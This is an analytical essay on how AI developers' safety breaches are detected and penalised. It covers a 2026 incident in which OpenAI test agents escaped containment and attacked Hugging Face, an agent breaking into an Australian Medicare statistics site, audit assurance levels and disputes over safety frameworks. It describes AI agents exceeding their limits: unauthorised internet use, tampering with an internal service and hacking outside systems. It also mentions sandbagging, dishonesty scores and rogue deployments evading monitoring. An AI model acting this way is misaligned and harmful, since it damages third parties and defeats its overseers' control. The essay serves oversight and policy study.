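In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them an unreleased research prototype. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. Neither company has reported any theft of OpenAI's model weights. But containing a dangerous model is also part of security, and the incident shows how long a developer can take to learn that its security has failed.

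Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had told the police. It still did not know which model the attacker had used.

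The technical report that OpenAI later published gives the following sequence:

- On 17 July, having learned of the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation.
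- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Accounts differ on who made the discovery. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI says the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report partly supports both versions. OpenAI's tool detected the agents' activity inside its network, but the company learned of the attack from the victim and needed the victim's evidence to link that activity to the attack.

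OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to another test of hacking skills, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. After a system failure on 4 July, investigators found that agents had tampered with an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

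In its report, OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the managers responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of what the agents were doing. Detection, the first step in the chain from breach to sanction, therefore requires the person who sees an alert to understand it and tell someone with the power to act.

Monitoring was also weaker in the tests than in OpenAI's products. The company had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran its products' automatic review system on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

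Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, later spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their own analysis, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But they needed OpenAI's permission to enter, and by then the attack was already public.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it entered the site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient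 records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach.

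Services Australia therefore learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, then waited at least 29 more before sending the email. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the wait. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the law had required it to tell the victim within 15 days, the period California allows for reports to the state, the email could still have arrived as late as 27 August, 69 days after the breach. With New York's 72-hour limit, it would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the breach.

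### What the cases imply for the chance of detection

The table compares the five incidents.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Not public | By April 2023 | July 2024, from the press |
| Medicare website, June 2026 | OpenAI | Within 54 days | After 84 days |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | After 9 days | After 5 days for the attack, 10 for who was behind it |
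| Recording device at OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Within days | About two weeks after OpenAI found it |
| Cathedral's test of Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, at least in part | Before Cathedral reported it | October 2026, from the press |

Hugging Face is the only outside victim in the table that noticed an attack on its own. It is a technology company with its own security team and AI-assisted monitoring, and the attackers left thousands of entries in its logs. Services Australia also had a round-the-clock security centre, but learned of the breach from OpenAI.

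A theft of model weights may have no victim outside the developer. The developer's logs would hold most of the evidence, though a cloud provider that hosts the weights might have some too. The theft would then resemble the 2023 intrusion, which outsiders heard about more than a year later. If the developer missed the theft, probably only the thief would know about it.

These five incidents also give too favourable a picture, because each eventually became public. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents. Even a complete list would cover only the cases OpenAI had found.

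A developer that breaks a promise to secure its model weights can have a very low chance of being caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer saves $20 million by neglecting its security for a year, and that the neglect has a 10% chance of leading to a theft. If the weights are stolen, the developer has a 50% chance of noticing. If it notices, outsiders have a 50% chance of hearing about the theft, and if they do, an investigator has a 50% chance of proving the neglect. The chance that the neglect is exposed and proved is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%, so the sanction would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter the neglect.

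This calculation leaves out employees and auditors, who could expose the neglect before a theft. It also leaves out the developer's interest in guarding weights that, according to IAPS, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. That interest is probably a stronger reason to protect the weights than the threat of a fine, but it doesn't include the harm a stolen model could do to other people.

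If a law required the developer to disclose every theft it noticed, the chance in the example would double to 2.5%. The sanction needed would still be $800 million, because half of all thefts would go unnoticed and most neglect would never lead to a theft.

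## Can outsiders tell whether safety tests were run and reported truthfully?

Safety reports are supposed to be public, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are complete or whether the tests behind them could have found a danger.

A developer can fail to keep a promise to publish test results in four ways:

| Failure | What outsiders see | What it takes to establish the failure |
|---|---|---|
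| No report | A released model with no report | The release itself |
| Late report | A report that appears after the model | Two dates |
| Unwelcome results left out | A report that looks complete | Records of every test, or someone who saw the results |
| Tests too weak to find the danger | A report with reassuring results | The model itself, and the time and skill to test it harder |

Outsiders can easily spot a missing or late report only when the developer releases the model. California doesn't require a public report for a model used only in-house, so outsiders can't conclude anything from the lack of one.

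A developer can make a dangerous model look safe by leaving out results, even if every number it reports is true. If a model passes a safety test half the time, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs, and the developer can accurately report only that run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current practice. It also notes that reports often don't convey how limited and uncertain the tests are.

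A weak test is even harder to challenge, because the developer may have reported everything it found. The testers may have spent too little time trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). If the company's safety framework doesn't specify how hard testers must try, a weak test may not break any promise.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

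One economic argument, called "unraveling," suggests that outsiders don't need to see missing results because they can draw conclusions from the silence. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the argument to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom.

Suppose five developers have models with safety ratings of 1 (worst), 2, 3, 4 and 5 (best), and each can prove its own rating. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 do better by publishing. The average among the silent ones then falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, so customers can infer that its rating is 1. By this argument, competition reveals the ratings without a law requiring disclosure.

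Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory experiment with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second player earned more when it was accurate.

About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed their number, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet helped them because the guessers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high. Over 45 rounds, play reached the predicted outcome only in the version where players swapped roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Readers of system cards seldom get feedback like that, since nobody announces the results a company left out.

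The argument also relies on conditions that AI safety reports don't meet. Customers can't penalize a company for withholding a result unless they know the result exists, and outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer ran. Customers also need a single scale of quality. If one developer reports a score on a biology exam and another describes a hacking exercise, a reader can't easily tell which model is safer, or what score would have been alarming.

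Another condition is that every company knows its own rating. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 paper by Dye, which showed that companies with poor results can hide among those with no results. Suppose five more developers that haven't tested their models join the example, and their true ratings also average 3. If the developers with a 1 and a 2 stay silent, the silent group has seven members and an average of about 2.6. The developer with a 2 now gains by staying silent, so the process stops there.

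Developers may also stay silent for reasons other than a bad result. Dranove and Jin note that a company with a good result may withhold it so that customers don't expect disclosure next time, when the result may be worse. They also discuss cigarette makers. None wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the news would have hurt sales of every brand. An AI developer with a slightly safer model than its rivals could be in the same position.

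### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Requiring companies to publish their test results could reveal bad results that they would otherwise hide by staying silent, but it could also discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that firms learn less about the risks of their products when they have to disclose whatever they learn.

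Suppose that a developer is considering a test that costs $10 million, and that good and bad results are equally likely. Compared with saying nothing, publishing a good result would earn the company $40 million, and publishing a bad one would cost it $30 million. If it may keep a bad result to itself, the test is worth

0.5 × $40 million + 0.5 × $0 = $20 million

and the company runs it. If it must publish either result, the test is worth

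0.5 × $40 million − 0.5 × $30 million = $5 million

which is less than the test costs, so nobody learns whether the model is dangerous.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. A duty to publish gives customers more of what companies know, but a voluntary rule leads companies to find out more. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state has some chance of discovering that a company holds a result. Otherwise, a company with a bad result could claim that it never ran the test.

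In their analysis, the problem disappears if the regulator can require companies to run the right tests and publish the results. In practice, regulators know too little to do this fully. For instance, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. The problem also disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were, because customers then get compensation and don't need the information. That would work less well for an AI catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay.

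Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it skips a test promised in its safety framework. But it can still avoid awkward results by promising fewer or vaguer tests.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies are reluctant to publish bad news. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, companies averaged only 32% on information about risks, lower than their average on capabilities. The index points out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that fear of regulatory action can stop companies and outside testers from reporting results to the government. But a low score doesn't show that disclosure rules have reduced testing, because a company may have withheld its results or never had any.

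Developers also have their own reasons to test, such as fixing faults before customers find them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, but argues that public information lets journalists, researchers and civil society help governments hold companies to account. These groups can do this much better when a published result looks wrong than when no result was published.

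### How weak tests miss a danger

Even a developer that publishes everything may miss a dangerous capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how this depends on the tests. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and set a threshold at 5. The tests for each level of danger have a detection rate, k, which is higher when testers put more effort into that level. If an AI system has reached level y, above the threshold y*, the chance that the tests have failed to show that it crossed is

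P(missed) = e^(−k × (y − y*))

where e is about 2.718. If k is 0.5 at every level, the tests miss a system at level 10 about 8% of the time. Now suppose that the testers run out of money for the most severe dangers, so that k drops to 0.1 above level 6. The exponent becomes −(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. If the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested range, the chance is above 80%.

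Good tests also give an earlier warning. If danger rises by one level in each period, tests with a constant rate of 0.5 reveal the crossing 1.5 periods late on average, when they reveal it at all. At four times that rate, the average lag is half a period. Testers who start late do worse, because they have less time to build the same tests and know less about how quickly the danger is growing. Bova and colleagues expect competition to have a similar effect, since a company racing to release first will allow less time for testing.

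These figures illustrate how the model works and don't measure real tests. The model assumes that all dangers can be measured on one scale and that tests never raise a false alarm. Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Still, the pattern resembles Anthropic's experience with its recent AI models, which have become too capable for its most concrete tests.

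### What an outside auditor would need

An outsider can't discover omitted results or weak tests from the published report alone. An auditor would need a version of the model without its safeguards, to learn what it can do if they fail, and a way to confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. The auditor would also need records of the company's own tests, including unsuccessful runs, and permission to question staff and choose its own methods. The company would have to agree not to train its models on the auditor's questions.

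Outside evaluators don't always get this much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the information that developers could share into levels. At the minimal level, evaluators would receive the developer's statements about its internal test runs, including any conflicting results. These would be useful, but evaluators would still have to trust the developer about how many runs there were.

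Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus the company's written statements | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; other systems; any deliberate concealment |
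| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
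| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs and selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, so it can find mistakes but not lies. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, so this is the first level at which it could expect to catch a company that reports only its best results.

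Suppose a company's records list 40 tests and it has misreported two of them. An auditor who repeats ten at random has a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two, and repeating 20 raises the chance to 76%. But if the company deleted a test from its records, repeating every test on the list wouldn't reveal the deletion. The auditor would need either an employee who remembers the test or a complete account of the company's computing, which only the two highest levels require.

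An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may have a well-controlled public product and a much riskier system in-house, and that a small change, such as giving a model a new tool, can make recent findings obsolete. They want auditors to examine the whole company and to withdraw their conclusions when conditions change.

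Audits could partly restore the unraveling argument. Unlike an ordinary reader of a system card, an auditor who asks for a test log and doesn't get it knows that the log is missing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

They estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, but these figures are very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought that even with heavy investment, AAL-3 might not be feasible before early 2027, or AAL-4 before late 2027.

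### How far outside access has come

Most third-party evaluators still test models from outside the companies that develop them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

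The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was more constrained. The visiting researchers could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis.

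An evaluator with good access may still be unable to show the public what it saw. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew heavily on unpublished evidence about automated research, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR says in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right not to publish it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of the text. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluator would state whether the cuts affected its conclusions.

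The EU's Code of Practice also commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors for the yearly audit. It will cover compliance with the law's requirements, so a company could pass with a safety framework that promises only weak tests.

### Do auditors excuse the companies that pay them?

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to overlook faults. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The rules already barred an audit firm from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

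The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Half kept the existing system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement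 didn't come only from hiring more honest people. But the researchers introduced the reforms together, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

A developer that can choose among auditors has a further advantage, even if all of them are honest. If three auditors assess the same model with independent, normally distributed errors, and the developer publishes only the most favourable assessment, it will be too favourable by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem with credit ratings, which companies could buy from several agencies. Reputation doesn't always help, because an inspector known for easy passes may attract more customers.

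Brundage and colleagues accept that rubber-stamping is a serious risk. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, publish the terms of each audit and create a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress set up for accountants after Enron. They also want research into other ways to pay for audits, such as through insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them in particular.

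Changing who pays evaluators might not be enough, because AI developers mostly choose which evaluators get access to their models. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may soften its criticism for fear of losing access to the next model. There are some signs that evaluators can resist this pressure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR still published the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

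Gujarat's reforms would be harder to apply to AI. The state had many plants and audit firms, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. With so few evaluators, random assignment could give a company an auditor who lacks the right expertise or used to work for a rival. Repeat checks look more practical. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests if the developer has kept the exact version of the model the first team tested.

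## How were the known breaches discovered, and what followed?

Few outsiders can inspect an AI company, so most checks on whether companies keep their safety promises start from what the companies publish. The broadest check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024, including Apple, which signed that July.

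Companies were scored on 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the text of the eight commitments they had signed. A company earned a point for each yes shown by its own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three questions on cybersecurity for the weights, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points on this commitment.

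Wang and colleagues based these scores on what companies disclose and did not observe what the companies do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves, while another may describe an insider-threat programme on its website and run it badly. Some of the companies with no points hardly develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them.

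OpenAI had the highest score, but it also faces more of the accusations described below than any other company. This may be partly because a company that publishes more gives its critics more to compare.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

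Outsiders could not have discovered this from public documents, because OpenAI did not publish how it allocated its computing power. The pledge was also hard to measure because it set no yearly share, so OpenAI could have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver. Breaking up the team made that argument less convincing, although OpenAI said that others in the company would continue the team's work.

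Ten months passed between the pledge and the press report. OpenAI suffered bad publicity but no known penalty, because the pledge was voluntary and gave nobody the power to enforce it.

### Google's late report and xAI's late framework

On 25 March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. It had promised at the White House to publish a report with each significant new public release. Journalists noticed within days that the report was missing. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short model card on 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. No penalty is known to have followed.

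Google's defence depends on what counts as a public release. Paying subscribers could already use the model, so any risks that a report should have described were already present. But the White House text doesn't specify whether a trial version counts.

xAI's missed deadline is harder to dispute. Its framework was due in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher describes it as consisting largely of placeholders. The more complete version came six months later. Anyone who opened the draft in February could see that it was unfinished, but the Seoul text set no penalty for being late.

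### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's finished framework contained an unusually clear rule, its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9%.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies, made the accusation using only xAI's own figures. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, since it can act on a computer as well as talk.

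The numerical threshold made the breach easy to show, but it was still unclear which models the threshold applied to. The next model in dispute, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. One published score isn't enough to tell whether the model became more honest or xAI adjusted it until it passed this particular test.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, this rating also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. Within a week of the release, the group accused OpenAI of omitting those safeguards.

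The evidence came from two OpenAI documents, the framework and the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged later in the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, although it admits that it has no definitive way to measure it.

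The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the relevant documents were not ambiguous.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in its two judgements. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high threshold for either cybersecurity or autonomy, but it applied the high rating for cybersecurity and concluded that the model fell short on autonomy. This doesn't prove a breach, because a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

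The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance".

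The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked a further question, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and said these confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

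The inference is plausible, but only Google knows which model was running. Google may also have evaluated the update, as it promised, and not published the results. The complaint would then be that outsiders had to rely on an evaluation of an older model, which is a weaker accusation than skipping the tests.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It uses three tiers to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are. At the highest tier for loss of control, for example, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether a model is evading human control.

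OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found that none of the models' system cards assigned a tier for any of the four risks. The group alleged at least three violations of SB 53. Its accusation came 11 days after Astra's release but about three months after the GPT-5.6 preview.

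OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, however, the framework does not assess loss of control.

The wording of the new framework supports both sides in part. OpenAI identifies it as its official framework under the Californian law, so it is hard to argue that an assessment under another policy is enough. But the company promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but does not promise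 to publish the tiers.

The accusation is therefore weakest on manipulation and strongest on loss of control. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk. Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

### The seven cases compared

None of the seven cases is known to have led to a fine or a court order.

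| Case | How outsiders found out | Time to discovery | Is the breach disputed? | Main obstacle to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% computing pledge | Insiders spoke to a journalist | About 10 months after the pledge | The pledge set no yearly share | No law covered it |
| Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro report | The model had no report | Days | Yes, over whether a trial version counts | No law covered it |
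| xAI's late framework | The draft was unfinished at the deadline | At once | Hardly | No law covered it |
| xAI's MASK threshold | xAI's score was above its own limit | As soon as both figures were public | Yes, over whether the rule covers coding models | No law covered it |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | The system card didn't appear to match the framework | Within a week | Yes, over what the framework requires | Vague wording |
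| Google's Deep Think update | A jump in a test score, then a new model card | About a week | Yes, over which model was running and what Google had tested | Missing evidence |
| OpenAI's risk tiers | The system cards left them out | 11 days to 3 months | Yes, over what OpenAI promised to publish | Vague wording and a small maximum fine |

For five of these accusations, the Midas Project is both the accuser and the source. The companies' published figures and dates are easy to check, but the group's interpretation of each promise is open to argument.

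### What the known cases leave out

In six of the seven cases, outsiders started from something public: a missing or unfinished document, a test score, or two documents that didn't match. They needed inside sources only for the computing pledge. This doesn't show that most broken promises are about documents, because those are the promises that outsiders can check.

Suppose companies commit 20 visible breaches, which leave a public trace, and 20 hidden ones, which don't. If outsiders discover 90% of the visible breaches and 10% of the hidden ones, they will know about 18 visible breaches and two hidden ones. Hidden breaches would then be a tenth of the known cases but half of all cases.

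The short discovery times in the table are misleading for a similar reason. A hidden breach with a 10% chance of discovery each year has only a 27% chance of being discovered within three years. Most of the promises are too recent for the table to include breaches that take many years to discover, so the average time to discovery will probably rise as older breaches are found.

None of the seven cases concerns an undeclared training run, neglected security for model weights, or training that continued during a promised pause. Companies may have kept those promises or broken them without leaving anything for outsiders to compare, and the known cases fit both explanations equally well.

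### Why quick discovery brought no penalty

Even when outsiders noticed a possible breach within days, the companies faced no known penalty. Fred Iklé asked what happens after an arms control violation is detected, and the same question applies to AI companies. In the cases before SB 53, there was no penalty to impose. In the later ones, vague wording, small fines and companies' freedom to rewrite their own rules were greater obstacles to enforcement than the difficulty of noticing a breach.

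It is too early to conclude that California will never enforce SB 53. Only three of the cases date from after the law took effect, and an unannounced investigation may be under way. Even if the state penalised half of all such cases, there would be a one-in-eight chance that it penalised none of these three.

**Vague wording.** The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the risk tiers are about what OpenAI promised, so more monitoring would not settle them. Vague wording does lower the chance of detection if detection includes proving the breach, but the remedy is a clearer rule or someone with the authority to interpret it. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, companies' frameworks have become more detailed but still have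 "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

The possible fines are small relative to OpenAI's value. If a court found that OpenAI committed all three alleged violations involving the risk tiers and imposed the maximum fine for each, the company would owe $3 million. Gallagher values it at $730 billion, about 240,000 times as much.

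An invented example shows how these obstacles compare. Suppose everyone notices a breach and knows which company committed it, the state could prove half of such breaches, and it sues in a tenth of the cases it could prove. If the fine is $1 million, the company's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $50,000. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected fine |
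|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| More monitoring to notice breaches | $50,000 |
| Clearer rules, so the state could prove 90% of breaches | $90,000 |
| The state sues in every case it could prove | $500,000 |
| The fine rises to $1 billion | $50 million |

More monitoring has no effect here because everyone already notices the breach, but it could matter more than anything else in the table for a hidden training run.

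A company can avoid a breach by changing its promise first. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish such a change, so outsiders who see a release that appears to break the published rule may have to wait a month to find out whether the company had already changed it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged GPT-5.3-Codex violation was especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

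Anthropic went further by choosing which of its promises the law would cover. It had endorsed SB 53, but the document it published under the law was a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in the framework when it dropped its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

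Anthropic did all this in public, and anyone could read both documents, so an investigator would have had nothing hidden to find. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic follows the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the document written to comply with the law. If every ambitious safety goal could lead to a fine, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them. A separate voluntary policy lets a company promise more than the law requires and revise it as the company learns. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for keeping its Preparedness Framework alongside its newer document, which is meant to meet baseline legal requirements.

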